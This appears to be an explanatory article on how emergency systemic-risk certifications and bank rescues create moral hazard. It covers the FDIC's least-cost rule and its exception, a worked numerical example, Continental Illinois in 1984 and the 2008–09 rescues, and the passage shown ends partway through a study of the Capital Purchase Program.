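# Moral hazard from emergency systemic-risk certifications, in banking and in AI

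## How an official rescue can encourage risk

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else will bear part of the loss. A fully insured driver may park on a less safe street, and a bank whose lenders expect the government to repay them may buy riskier assets. Related ideas include charity hazard, in which people take less care because they expect government relief after a disaster, and the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm has less to fear from a lawsuit because it could not pay for the harm it might cause.

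Governments can create moral hazard when they step in to prevent a financial collapse. Officials often need special legal permission to protect people who would otherwise lose money. US law grants it through what can be called a systemic-risk certification, a formal finding by officials that a failure threatens the wider economy or public. In March 2023, officials used such certifications to protect the large depositors of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. A certification may well stop a panic, but in later years firms and their lenders may count on an implicit guarantee, a rescue that people expect although no law promises it. Economists developed this argument for banks, and it now comes up in disputes about the companies that build the most capable AI models.

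### The systemic risk exception

When a US bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it over as receiver, disposes of its assets and settles claims, in place of ordinary bankruptcy. The FDIC insures each customer's deposits at a bank up to $250,000, out of a fund that banks pay into. Anyone with more than that in one bank is an uninsured depositor and could lose part of the excess.

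Since 1991 the FDIC has had to handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, a duty called least-cost resolution. Under section 1823 of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, it may not add to the fund's losses by protecting deposits above the insured amount or other creditors. The systemic risk exception lifts these limits for a particular bank. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and at least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President, must then determine that the least-cost method would seriously harm economic conditions or financial stability, and that another action would avoid or reduce the harm. The FDIC may then spend more than the least-cost method requires, for instance by paying uninsured depositors in full, but only to wind up a bank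 for which it is already the receiver.

Congress added that last restriction in 2010, after regulators had used the exception to support banks that were still open. Congress passed the 1991 law in response to the banking crisis of the 1980s. During that crisis, regulators often let troubled banks stay open and the losses grew, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). Before 1991, the FDIC weighed cost as one goal among several, so the present rule, even with its exception, leaves officials less freedom than they had then.

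After a certification, the FDIC must recover any loss to its fund through a special assessment on the banking industry, and it must consider who benefited when setting the rates. Surviving banks therefore pay, which spares the taxpayer but cannot deter the bank that failed. The Treasury Secretary must document the decision and notify two congressional committees within three days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, must report on the decision, including its likely effect on the "incentives and conduct" of banks and uninsured depositors. A recent amendment also requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on its own supervision.

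So the law calls for a study of moral hazard, but only after the money is committed. A second certification lets the Treasury Secretary put a failing financial company into FDIC receivership. Under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, it needs the same two-thirds votes in most cases, but the Secretary must consider beforehand the action's potential "to increase excessive risk taking" by creditors, counterparties and shareholders.

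Congress may loosen the least-cost rule by another route. According to Congress Docket's summary, the *Least Cost Exception Act* (2025) would let the FDIC choose a method other than the cheapest, particularly one that does not involve the largest banks. The House Rules Committee's July 2026 text of a broader bill, the Main Street Capital Access Act, contains a section of the same name. The House passed that bill on 21 July, according to the Office of Rep. Barry Loudermilk's *‘Main Street Capital Access Act’ Passes House with Two Rep. Loudermilk-Sponsored Provisions* (2026).

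### Whom a rescue spares

The word "bailout" lumps together groups in quite different positions. Depositors have lent money to the bank and can usually withdraw it at once. Bondholders and other creditors have typically lent for a fixed term. Because they can't withdraw early, they protect themselves in advance through the interest they demand. Shareholders own whatever remains after the debts are paid. Their potential gains are unlimited, but limited liability caps their losses at what they invested. Managers choose the bank's risks and have their pay and jobs at stake.

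Depositors and bondholders can both exert market discipline, the pressure creditors put on a firm by charging more, or leaving, when it takes more risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress limited deposit insurance partly because it expected people with large balances to be sophisticated enough to watch their banks. When officials pay uninsured depositors in full, large depositors have less reason to watch. If officials let bondholders take losses, as they did in 2023, bondholders at other banks arguably still have a reason to watch those banks.

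Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016), in *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking*, argue that insuring a bank's shareholders and managers against risk can only worsen their incentives, because they control how much risk the bank takes. A guarantee for creditors, who do not make that decision, affects risk-taking indirectly by changing what they charge the bank, and under certain assumptions it can even make the bank safer.

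### A worked example

Suppose a firm can choose between two projects. One earns 5 for certain. The other is a gamble that earns 12 with probability 0.8 and loses 40 with probability 0.2. The owners have only 15 to lose, so if the gamble fails, they lose 15 and the firm's creditors lose the other 25.

On average the gamble earns 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 40 = 1.6. Since the safe project earns 5, the gamble wastes 3.4, whoever ends up paying. Suppose that the creditors can see which project the firm chooses, and that they expect no rescue. Their expected loss on the gamble is 0.2 × 25 = 5, and they charge that much for bearing it. The gamble is then worth this to the owners:

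0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 15 − 5 = 1.6

The charge has put the whole cost of the gamble back on the people who decide, and they choose the safe project.

Now suppose the creditors believe that the government will cover their losses with probability *q*. Their expected loss falls to 5(1 − *q*), and competition among lenders lowers the charge accordingly. The gamble is now worth 1.6 + 5*q* to the owners, so it beats the safe project when 5*q* exceeds 3.4, or when *q* exceeds 0.68.

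| Expected chance of rescue (*q*) | Creditors' charge for the gamble | Gamble's worth to the owners | Owners' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.6 | Safe project |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 4.1 | Safe project |
| 0.68 | 1.6 | 5.0 | Indifferent |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 6.1 | Gamble |
| 1 | 0 | 6.6 | Gamble |

The owners in this example lose all 15 when the gamble fails, whether or not the creditors are rescued. They gamble because borrowing has become cheap. In the last row, 1.6 of their expected 6.6 comes from the project and the other 5 from whoever pays for the rescue. After a bank failure, officials often point out that the shareholders lost everything, but rescuing the creditors can still encourage risk when that is true.

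The firm's choice changes only when *q* crosses a threshold. A rise from 0 to 0.5 halves the creditors' charge but leaves the choice unchanged, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 changes it. Other figures would move the threshold, but in general a rescue can shift expectations a lot without changing anyone's behavior, and a later, smaller rescue can then have a large effect on behavior.

### Why a promise of no rescue is hard to keep

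A government could try to hold *q* at zero by announcing that it will never protect creditors. If creditors believe the announcement, the firm in the example picks the safe project. But suppose that a gamble has failed anyway. Creditors are about to lose 25, and officials fear that the loss will set off runs on other firms and cost the economy 60. Paying the 25 now looks better than refusing, since refusing cannot undo the gamble. The government may have been sincere when it made the announcement, and its aims may not have changed. But creditors who can foresee this decision have no reason to believe the announcement. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

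Macey and Holdcroft argue in *Failure Is an Option* that policymakers would like to commit to refusing a bailout while a bank is healthy, but that politicians who face unsettled markets and anxious voters will always bail out institutions they deem too big to fail. These are institutions whose collapse would do so much financial damage that people expect governments to prevent it. According to the Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Capital*, creditors who doubt the commitment in the years before a crisis lend cheaply to the largest banks, which gives those banks an advantage over smaller ones.

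Governments do not always rescue failing firms. The US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail in 2008. Yet the Mercatus Center counts even that case as evidence that the government's commitment not to bail out firms had weak credibility, because Reserve Primary, a large money market fund, had bought a lot of Lehman's debt in the preceding months, apparently assuming that regulators would protect it. That motive is an inference. The argument still holds if rescue is uncertain, and in the example a chance of about seven in ten is enough.

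Officials also decide within days, on poor information. If they refuse a rescue and a panic follows, everyone sees the mistake, but an unnecessary rescue of creditors looks like a success because markets calm down. The Congressional Research Service therefore warns of "itchy trigger fingers", since other banks might have withstood the 2023 withdrawals on their own, and no one can now find out.

Voting rules and reporting duties might make a refusal to rescue banks more believable, since they make a rescue harder to arrange. The evidence for this is modest at best. Congress attached more conditions in 2010 to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending than to the FDIC's exception, the Congressional Research Service notes, but the Federal Reserve still lent aggressively in the COVID-19 pandemic and opened a new emergency programme in 2023. In August 2024, regulators also issued guidance, described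 in GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), that certain large banking organisations should not assume use of the exception in their plans for an orderly failure. That guidance does not bind the officials who will be in office when a plan fails.

Chari and Kehoe (2013), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, show that limiting firms' debt relative to their value can remove the government's incentive to rescue them. The government then has less need to promise that it won't rescue firms, because it would choose not to anyway.

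### When only a joint failure brings rescue

The probability *q* may also depend on what other firms do. Suppose ten firms each have the same two projects as before, and the government rescues creditors only if at least five firms fail together. A firm that expects the other nine to choose the safe project knows that it would fail alone, so *q* is 0, the gamble is worth 1.6, and it chooses the safe project too. If the other nine all gamble on the same event, such as a rise in house prices, a firm that joins them can fail only when they all do. Then *q* is 1 and the gamble is worth 6.6, so the firm gambles too. In both cases, firms do what they expect the others to do, so either pattern can continue.

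The rescue policy rewards firms for resembling one another, because the gamble beats the safe project only if they bet on the same event. If the ten firms gambled on unrelated events, a failing firm would be joined by at least four others only about 9 percent of the time. The gamble would then be worth roughly 2, and all ten would do better with the safe project.

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, derive such a policy from the government's own incentives. In their model, banks decide before any crisis how much short-term debt to take on and how much cash to keep in reserve. More short-term debt lets a bank grow, but leaves it in need of new funds if a shock comes. The central bank can then cut borrowing costs, but this affects the whole economy and also finances projects that don't merit funding. Much of that harm is about the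 same whether few banks need help or many, while the benefit grows with the size of the troubled sector. The central bank therefore has little choice but to help when nearly all banks have been reckless, though it won't help if only a few have.

Two outcomes are then possible in the same economy. If banks expect a tough central bank, they stay smaller and hold enough reserves to survive, and the central bank has no reason to cut rates. If they expect a soft one, they expand and hold no reserves, and in a crisis only an extreme rate cut keeps them running. The soft outcome can sustain itself when

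*w* × *i* ≥ *L*

where *i* is the scale that banks reach when they expect help, *w* is the value officials place on each unit of banking activity saved, less the subsidy needed to save it, and *L* is the harm done by the rate cut. Expecting help raises *i*, and a higher *i* makes the help worth giving. Bigger banks and banks with more political influence also make the condition easier to meet. Splitting large banks into small ones achieves nothing in this model, because the trouble lies in what the banks do together. Farhi and Tirole favour a cap on short-term debt or, equivalently, a minimum level of reserves. Where regulation is costly, they would confine it to the institutions that officials are most tempted to rescue. When they let banks choose how closely their risks move together, the banks choose the closest possible match, although standard financial theory would have them seek risks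 unlike everyone else's.

The Bank of England had already published a related model in 2007, in Acharya and Yorulmazer's *Too many to fail*. When only a few banks fail, the regulator can let the survivors buy them, but when many fail, it is likely to rescue some or all of them. A bank therefore has a reason to differ from the others, since it can buy failed rivals cheaply if it survives, and a reason to resemble them, since it may be rescued if they all fail together. Banks herd when the possible rescue is worth more to them than the chance to buy rivals cheaply. The effect is stronger for small banks, so a policy aimed only at the largest banks would miss it. Acharya and Yorulmazer also study the sale of failed banks in *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* (2007). Farhi and Tirole summarise this line of work as showing that helping healthy banks buy failed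 ones has much the same benefit during a crisis as rescuing the failed ones, but encourages banks to differ beforehand.

Similar portfolios are weak evidence that this is happening. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) lists several other reasons why banks invest in the same assets. Banks imitate each other, their managers worry about their reputations, and regulation pushes them toward certain types of investment.

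### The case that support makes firms more careful

An opposing theory holds that the promise of a rescue can make banks more careful. A bank's owners lose its future profits if it fails, so the more secure those profits are, the more reason the owners have to protect them. In *Bank Bailouts*, a 1999 working paper published in 2003, Levy Yeyati and Cordella model a central bank that commits in advance to rescuing banks in certain circumstances, such as a severe downturn. The commitment makes a bank more valuable to its owners, and in the model this "value effect" outweighs the moral hazard. *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (2014) applies similar reasoning to contagion, arguing that a bank has more to gain from checking its own loans carefully when it is protected from the collapse of other banks.

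Both arguments concern dangers that the bank does not control. Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez extend the idea to a bank's own risks, which can be illustrated by changing the example above, where the creditors saw the firm's choice and charged accordingly. Suppose instead that they must set their terms first and cannot change them. Expecting a gamble, they charge 6.25, which averages 5 because they collect it only if the firm survives. For the owners, the safe project is now worth 5 − 6.25 = −1.25, and the gamble is still worth 1.6, so they gamble although nobody expects a rescue. A guaranteed rescue of the creditors would remove the charge, leaving the safe project worth 5 and the gamble 6.6. The owners would still prefer the gamble, but its advantage would shrink from 2.85 to 1.6, because a firm that chooses the safe project would always have paid the charge, while one that gambles would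 have paid only if it survived. If future profits worth another 10 also depended on survival, the gamble's advantage would fall by 2 in either case. The owners would then still gamble without the guarantee, by a margin of 0.85, but with it they would choose the safe project, by a margin of 0.4.

Whether a guarantee does harm therefore depends on how many creditors can observe a firm's risk and adjust their terms to it. In the model of Cordella and colleagues, a guarantee makes a bank less careful if such creditors hold a large enough share of its debt. Their equations imply that this threshold equals the bank's probability of failure, so if a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing, these creditors need to hold only a little over 2 percent of its debt for a guarantee to make it less careful. Guarantees avoid this effect mainly at opaque banks that are already in some danger, and only if the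 bank's capital is fixed. When banks can choose how much to borrow, guarantees lead them to borrow more, and risk rises in every case.

The value effect also lacks clear support in one international comparison. *Bank Regulation and Risk Taking Incentives* found that deposit insurance was associated with a higher value for banks' future business, which should restrain risk, but the association disappeared after an adjustment for the possibility that countries' circumstances influence whether they adopt it.

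This theory is also hard to use in defense of the systemic risk exception. The central bank in Levy Yeyati and Cordella's model states in advance which misfortunes it will cover and keeps to that. Officials make a certification at their discretion after a bank fails, and the statutory test concerns the damage a least-cost resolution would do, not whether bad luck or bad management caused the failure. The value effect depends on the government refusing to rescue banks that caused their own trouble, but a government that finds it hard to refuse help in a crisis will also find it hard to refuse those banks.

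### What would count as evidence

Official reviews have relied on theory and expert opinion. GAO's first review of the exception, *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010), has "moral hazard concerns" in its subtitle. For its 2025 review, GAO read 18 studies and interviewed four academics, who generally agreed that protecting all deposits can make banks take more risk and depositors monitor them less. This informed judgement indicates the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size.

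Prices offer a more direct test. A Bank of England paper by Siegert and Willison, quoted in Digital Finance Analytics' *When Are Banks Too Big To Fail?*, describes the funding costs of banks that investors expect governments to save as "artificially low and insensitive to risk". The insensitivity is stronger evidence than the low cost. A large bank might borrow cheaply because it is well run or holds a wide spread of assets, but its costs should still rise when it takes more risk. If they don't, its creditors probably expect someone else to pay. Prices can show what creditors expect, but not whether the bank takes more risk as a result. In the example, the charge for the gamble can fall from 5 to 1.7 before the firm changes anything.

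Creditors' behaviour matters most where prices reveal little, as with business accounts that earn almost no interest. Uninsured depositors who still expect losses can be expected to leave banks that grow riskier, or split their money to stay under the insured limit. If they think the government will save only large banks, they can be expected to move their money there, and the Congressional Research Service warns that small banks could lose business in this way. Cordella and colleagues cite solid evidence that depositors and investors recognise banks in danger of failing, but also that prices jump when an audit suddenly reveals what a bank holds. The jumps suggest that creditors had incomplete information. If they withdraw their money only in a bank's last week, they do little to restrain the choices it made years before.

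If the prospect of rescue creates moral hazard, banks whose chance of rescue has risen should borrow more, keep fewer liquid assets, make riskier loans or crowd into the same investments, compared with similar banks whose chance has not changed. The comparison group is essential because rules tend to tighten after a rescue. In the months after March 2023, for example, US regulators proposed higher capital and long-term debt requirements for large banks. Stricter rules can reduce a bank's risk while its creditors grow more confident of rescue, so a simple before-and-after comparison could miss the moral hazard.

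## Continental Illinois, 1984

Economists had an early chance to measure creditors' expectations in September 1984, when a US regulator told Congress that he could not foresee letting the largest banks fail. He was defending the May 1984 rescue of Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that was then the country's seventh-largest. The hearing popularized the phrase "too big to fail", and investors could soon read in a newspaper which banks the phrase covered.

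### A bank that lived on large deposits

In the mid-1970s Continental's managers set out to make it one of the country's biggest lenders to companies, and by 1981 it was the biggest. According to the FDIC's chapter *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, its domestic business lending grew by 180 percent in five years, while Citibank's grew by about 62 percent. Stock analysts admired the results. A few competitors wondered how Continental could lend so cheaply, and one said in 1981 that it was making fixed-rate loans at 16 percent when the standard rate for good customers was 20 percent.

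Illinois law barred banks from opening branches, so Continental had few household customers to supply steady deposits. These core deposits fell from 30 percent of its total in 1977 to just under 20 percent in 1981. Continental borrowed the rest from other banks, companies and foreign investors, mostly for short periods, because short-term money was cheaper. At the time, deposit insurance had a limit of $100,000 and excluded deposits held abroad. Carlson and Rose (2016) calculate in *Can a Bank Run Be Stopped?* that it covered only about 15 percent of Continental's deposits.

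Continental's first serious trouble came in July 1982 with the failure of Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that had sold it $1 billion of oil and gas loans. Many of Penn Square's loans were nearly worthless. Continental's lenders then responded roughly as the theory of market discipline predicts, by demanding substantially higher rates on its certificates of deposit, which are large fixed-term deposits that investors can trade. Continental turned to foreign lenders, who charged even more.

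By early 1984 that pressure is harder to see. In March, borrowers had fallen behind on 9.2 percent of Continental's loans, compared with a median of 3.6 percent at the other 19 largest banks. Yet Carlson and Rose find that Continental paid about the same average rates for its funds as the other banks did. Its lenders may have been counting on a rescue. But an average can hide a premium on the newest deposits, and Continental's preference for short-term funding would have held its costs down anyway.

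Some expectation of rescue existed before 1984. The FDIC's chairman told Congress in *Federal Assistance to Continental Illinois Corporation and Continental Illinois National Bank* (Isaac, 1984) that it was already "conventional wisdom" that the authorities would never let depositors lose money in a sizable bank. In 1980, the FDIC had lent $325 million to keep First Pennsylvania, a $9 billion bank, open.

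### The run and the guarantee

On 8 May 1984 a financial newswire carried a rumour that Continental might fail, together with the bank's denial. Overseas depositors began to withdraw their money. The Comptroller of the Currency, C. T. Conover, whose office supervises nationally chartered banks, took the rare step of publicly denying that his office had sought help for Continental. The withdrawals continued, and by 11 May Continental had borrowed $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve. A $4.5 billion credit line from 16 large banks also failed to stop the run. Carlson and Rose find that private lenders pulled out about $10 billion, or 30 percent of the bank's funding, between 8 and 17 May. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost 10 percent of its deposits in about two weeks during one of the worst runs of 2008.

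Large creditors ran, but they may still have expected a rescue. A lender whose deposit is about to mature gives up almost nothing by leaving, so it has little reason to accept even a small chance of loss or delay.

On 17 May the regulators announced a temporary package. The FDIC and a group of banks put in $2 billion, to be repaid only after depositors. The Federal Reserve promised to meet any unusual need for cash, and 24 banks offered a larger credit line. The FDIC also promised to protect "all depositors and other general creditors of the bank", whatever permanent solution it chose. Isaac put insured accounts at slightly more than $3 billion and the other claims at more than $30 billion, so the promise covered about ten times as much money as the insurance.

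Isaac denied that the FDIC had raised the insurance limit. He argued that it had only ruled out closing the bank and paying off the insured depositors, and that the remaining options, a merger or direct aid, would protect every general creditor. The legal basis was a 1950 provision that let the FDIC's board support a failing bank, whatever the cost, if it judged the bank "essential" to its community. The wording was loose enough for the board to consider the whole financial system, not just Chicago. Finding a bank essential served much the same purpose as a modern systemic-risk certification, but the board could do it alone.

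Even this promise only slowed the run, and private lenders withdrew another $7 billion by late July. Carlson and Rose examined which US banks pulled out and found little sign that fear of loss drove the first wave. The banks that withdrew most in May tended to hold plenty of liquid assets already. Over the summer, banks with large exposures relative to their size were more likely to leave. Some may have doubted the FDIC's word, and others may have disliked being publicly linked to a troubled bank. Although the explicit guarantee did not stop lenders from leaving, it may have removed most of their reason to charge for risk.

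In July, having found no buyer, the FDIC acquired $4.5 billion of bad loans for $3.5 billion and supplied $1 billion of new capital. In return it received the right to 80 percent of Continental's parent company. The existing shareholders kept the other 20 percent, but the FDIC had an option, which it later exercised, to buy all 40.3 million of their shares for about $400 if it lost enough on the loans. Regulators also replaced the top managers and most of the board, and the FDIC gained the right to sue former officers and directors. The FDIC's final loss was about $1.1 billion.

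The May promise did not cover the parent company's bondholders, but the rescue protected them too. The parent's loan contracts prevented the FDIC from putting capital directly into the bank, so the money went through the parent. Isaac thought the bondholders would have lost little anyway, because the parent's other assets roughly equaled its debts.

Isaac told Congress that "there has been no bailout", citing what happened to the bank's shareholders and managers. The R Street Institute, a think tank, more precisely describes the episode as a bailout of the bank's creditors.

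### How a remark became a list

Conover testified before a House subcommittee on 19 September 1984. Its chairman, Fernand St Germain, asked whether he could foresee letting one of the eleven "money center" banks fail, meaning the large international banks that borrow heavily from other institutions. Conover admitted he could not, because regulators had no way to handle such a large bank after it failed. Another member, Stewart McKinney, promptly called such banks "too big to fail". Carlson and Rose note that the press had used the phrase since at least July, but many people regard Conover's testimony as the first time an official indicated that large banks might not be allowed to fail.

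According to the FDIC's history, Conover said that he would have preferred to treat large and small banks alike, but that no mechanism for doing so yet existed. The FDIC suggests that "too big to liquidate" would have been more accurate than "too big to fail", because Continental's shareholders and managers had suffered much as they would have in a failure.

Newspapers left out most of this. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in the Milken Institute's *The Big Keep Getting Bigger*, reported that the government "won't currently allow any of the nation's 11 largest banks to fail". The *Journal*'s list also went beyond the nationally chartered banks that Conover supervised. The list had no basis in law or regulation, and no agency had issued it, but it gave investors the names of specific banks.

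### What share prices revealed

O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, used an event study to measure how bank shares responded to the announcement. An event study estimates how a share would normally have moved given the wider market, and attributes any remaining change around an announcement to the news. Shares in the banks that the policy seemed to cover gained value, while shares in other banks lost value. The size of the effect varied with a bank's solvency and size.

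Investors responded to the *Journal*'s version of the policy rather than the one Conover had intended. Allen, Cyree and colleagues (2018), in *An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail After the Dodd-Frank Act*, add that the gains extended to all the banks on the newspaper's list, including those outside Conover's authority. An implicit guarantee can thus cover firms that no official meant to protect. It is also hard to withdraw because there is no document to repeal.

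The gain is good evidence that investors thought the policy valuable to shareholders. They probably expected the listed banks to attract deposits more easily and borrow more cheaply, like the firm in the earlier worked example. They are unlikely to have expected a rescue of shareholders, because Continental's had just lost four-fifths of their company. The losses at other banks fit this explanation, since those banks would have to compete for the same deposits. Investors may also have thought the excluded banks had some chance of rescue, then lowered their estimate when the list appeared. If so, the list weakened market discipline at the eleven listed banks and strengthened it at others.

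A one-day price change reflects only what investors had not already expected. Creditors had watched the FDIC protect everyone at Continental in May, so the full value of the expected guarantee could be larger than the September gain. The estimate could also be too high, because the listed banks had much in common, including large loans to Latin America, and other news about those loans at the time would have moved their shares together.

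According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, critics of the policy charged that protected banks would borrow more cheaply and take more risk. O'Hara and Shaw's results support the first charge much better than the second. Share prices would also rise if the "value effect" in Levy Yeyati and Cordella's theory were making the listed banks more careful. Only the banks' later conduct could show whether they had taken more risk or become more careful. A test would have to track lending and borrowing at the listed banks and at banks just below the cutoff, and even that comparison would mislead if the list had made the excluded banks more cautious.

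Later studies disagree about how much too-big-to-fail status was worth. Brewer and Jagtiani found that banks paid at least $14 billion in extra premiums for mergers that took them past a size at which investors might consider them too big to fail (summarised in Allen and colleagues). Minton, Stulz and Taboada found that banks did not gain value by crossing such thresholds between 1987 and 2006 (discussed in CAIA, 2018). Managers may have overpaid for the status, or the thresholds, which researchers have to choose themselves, may not match the sizes investors believed were too big to fail.

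### Would hundreds of smaller banks have failed?

Regulators justified the guarantee mainly by the harm they expected without it. In testimony reproduced in the Cato Institute's *Bank Runs*, Conover said that losses for depositors and creditors could have caused "a national, if not an international, financial crisis". The most concrete evidence was the exposure of smaller banks. Almost 2,300 of them kept nearly $6 billion at Continental, often in return for services such as processing payments. For 66 of these banks, the amount exceeded their entire capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer, and for another 113 it was between half and all of their capital.

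These figures measure the banks' exposure, which was much larger than the losses a failure would have caused. Staff of the House Banking Committee objected that the FDIC had ignored each bank's $100,000 of insurance and the proceeds from selling Continental's assets. Isaac replied that the FDIC had never claimed that all these banks would fail. He estimated that the small banks would have lost more than $1 billion, enough to cause a number of failures, and that a long liquidation would have frozen the rest of their money.

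Isaac's own estimate implies far fewer than 179 bank failures. A loss of $1 billion on $6 billion is about 17 percent. At that rate, a bank with its entire capital at Continental would have lost a sixth of it and survived, and only a bank with about six times its capital there would have lost all of it. The FDIC eventually lost even less, 3.27 percent of Continental's assets, although a hurried liquidation would probably have recovered less than the FDIC did over many years. Frozen deposits were arguably the greater danger, since a solvent bank can fail if it can't reach its cash.

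The case for a rescue looks stronger when it rests on the exposure of larger institutions. Carlson and Rose think it highly likely that some money market funds, which investors treated as almost as safe as cash, would have taken losses if Continental had failed. Those funds also lent to many other big financial firms, and several large banks had significant sums at Continental. A week after the May announcement, rumours of funding trouble at another large bank, Manufacturers Hanover, cut its share price by 11 percent in a day. Officials reasonably feared a wider panic, even if their best-known statistic exaggerated one part of it, but that does not settle whether they needed to protect every creditor in full.

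### What creditors learned

In 1983 the FDIC began testing a "modified payoff", hoping to strengthen market discipline. Insured depositors received all their money, while other creditors immediately received only the share of their claims that the agency expected to recover from the failed bank's assets. The FDIC used the method 13 times, mostly in March and April 1984. In May it protected all depositors and creditors at Continental, and the experiment effectively ended.

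A depositor with more than $100,000 could conclude that a bank's size mattered more than its prudence. Isaac conceded that the FDIC had never liquidated a large bank and left its uninsured depositors at risk, which gave the impression that large banks were safer for them. Managers and shareholders had more reason to fear a bank's failure, but Continental's top managers kept their jobs for almost two years after Penn Square failed, and the bank kept paying its dividend during that time.

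To restore some doubt about future rescues, Gerald Corrigan, president of the New York Federal Reserve, later proposed "constructive ambiguity", under which officials would avoid letting any bank or depositor feel certain of protection. William Seidman, who succeeded Isaac at the FDIC, wrote that regulators agreed to the policy but that market participants knew the largest institutions would always count as too big to fail. In 1991 Congress restricted such rescues but kept the systemic risk exception, which the Minneapolis Fed's *Fixing FDICIA* criticises as too broad.

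## The bank rescues of 2008 and 2009

Continental Illinois's shareholders lost almost everything in 1984. Officials treated shareholders more gently in the crisis of 2008, when they first used the systemic risk exception that Congress had created in 1991. Between September 2008 and March 2009 they announced five emergency actions that depended on it. None involved a bank in receivership, and in 2010 Congress limited the exception to banks in receivership. The banks stayed open, so their owners and managers could benefit along with their creditors.

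### Five promises

| Action | What officials promised | What happened | Cost or gain to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachovia, September 2008 | The FDIC would bear losses beyond the first $42 billion on $312 billion of assets, so that Citigroup could buy the bank | Wells Fargo bought Wachovia without aid | No cost |
| Guarantee programme, October 2008 | The FDIC would guarantee new bank debt, and balances above the insured limit in accounts that earn no interest | Banks raised more than $600 billion of guaranteed debt | Gain on the debt, loss on the deposits, gain overall |
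| Citigroup, November 2008 | The government would bear 90 percent of losses beyond the first $39.5 billion on about $300 billion of assets | Losses stayed far below the threshold, and the agreement ended in December 2009 | Gain, mainly from preferred stock |
| Bank of America, January 2009 | The government would share losses on $118 billion of assets | The parties never completed the deal | Gain of $425 million, as a termination fee |
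| Legacy loan plan, March 2009 | The FDIC would guarantee the borrowing of funds that bought troubled loans from banks | The plan never got past a pilot | No cost |

The Congressional Research Service counts all five as uses of the exception. GAO found in 2010 that the Treasury Secretary had certified only three: Wachovia, the guarantee programme and Citigroup. For Bank of America and the legacy loan plan, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommended certification and officials announced the aid, but the Secretary had not signed a certification.

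Announcing a rescue can reassure creditors as much as a certification. Bank of America paid $425 million for a guarantee that never took effect, because the parties accepted that the news alone had raised confidence in the bank. But an announcement doesn't trigger the law's safeguards, such as notice to Congress and review by the GAO. Even at Citigroup, the certification came nearly two months after the announcement.

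At Wachovia, officials expected the least-cost method to cost the insurance fund nothing, but it would have imposed losses on foreign depositors, holders of subordinated debt (which ranks behind other debt) and possibly senior noteholders. The certification therefore served to protect creditors. Regulators had recently used the least-cost method to close another large lender, Washington Mutual, and its bondholders had lost heavily. Officials feared that doing the same at Wachovia would frighten the creditors of other banks.

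The guarantee programme reached much further. Officials enrolled every eligible bank automatically, including healthy ones, and let banks opt out, so that joining would not mark a bank as weak. More than 90 percent of the banks with over $10 billion in assets stayed in. Treasury noted that other countries had begun to guarantee deposits and bank debt, and that money might flow wherever the protection looked strongest. GAO found some support for the agencies' reading of the law, but questioned whether the exception allowed aid to a whole industry.

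By the end of 2009 the FDIC had collected $11.0 billion in fees and surcharges and faced $6.6 billion in claims. Nearly all the claims came from the deposit guarantee, which had brought in only $639 million. The debt guarantee had led to one claim, for $2 million. Large banks issued most of the guaranteed debt, and most of the banks that failed were small, so in effect the large banks' fees covered losses at small ones.

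The overall profit does not show that banks paid a full price for their protection, because an insurer that charges too little can still make money if the disaster doesn't happen. Some market observers estimated that the guarantee cut the interest on certain bonds by more than 1.4 percentage points. The FDIC's basic fee for debt of a year or longer was 1 percentage point, so the banks that issued those bonds would have saved at least 0.4 points before later surcharges.

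Owners could gain from a rescue, as Citigroup's did. Its shares closed at $3.77 on the Friday before the announcement, rose 58 percent on the Monday and had more than doubled by the end of the week. They had traded above $14 earlier that month, so shareholders had still lost a great deal, and the agreement limited dividends and executive pay. But the prospect of such aid can make a gamble more attractive to owners than the prospect of a rescue for creditors alone. In the earlier worked example, a firm gambled once the chance of rescue, *q*, passed 0.68. If a rescue also saved the owners 5 of the 15 they would otherwise lose, the gamble would be worth 1.6 + 6*q* to them, and they would choose it once *q* passed about 0.57.

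### Banks approved for aid and banks turned away

Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, measured how banks behaved under a different programme, the Capital Purchase Program. Treasury began buying preferred stock in banks through it in October 2008 and eventually invested $205 billion in 707 firms. A separate law funded the programme and required no systemic-risk certification. Banks had to apply, and officials rejected some, which gave researchers a comparison group.

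A working paper of the same name, Duchin and Sosyura (2012), describes the method, though its estimates may differ a little from the published ones. Duchin and Sosyura used company filings to identify 416 listed banks that had applied, leaving out the 17 largest institutions, some of which regulators may have pressed to take part. Officials approved 329 and did not approve 87. Duchin and Sosyura measured how each group changed between 2006–2008 and 2009–2010, then subtracted the change at the unapproved banks from the change at the approved ones, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the recession. For mortgages, they could also see the applications that banks rejected and compare decisions within a single census tract of roughly 4,000 people, so a shift in who was asking for loans would be unlikely to mislead them.

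Officials favoured healthier banks, so approved and unapproved banks differed from the start. Duchin and Sosyura therefore paired each unapproved bank with an approved one of similar size and financial condition. In a second approach, they used the fact that banks were more likely to win approval if they were based in the districts of House members who sat on two key finance subcommittees. This advantage presumably had little to do with how the banks lent, although a bank with a well-placed representative might also expect help in a later crisis and lend more freely for that reason. The results were similar under both approaches.

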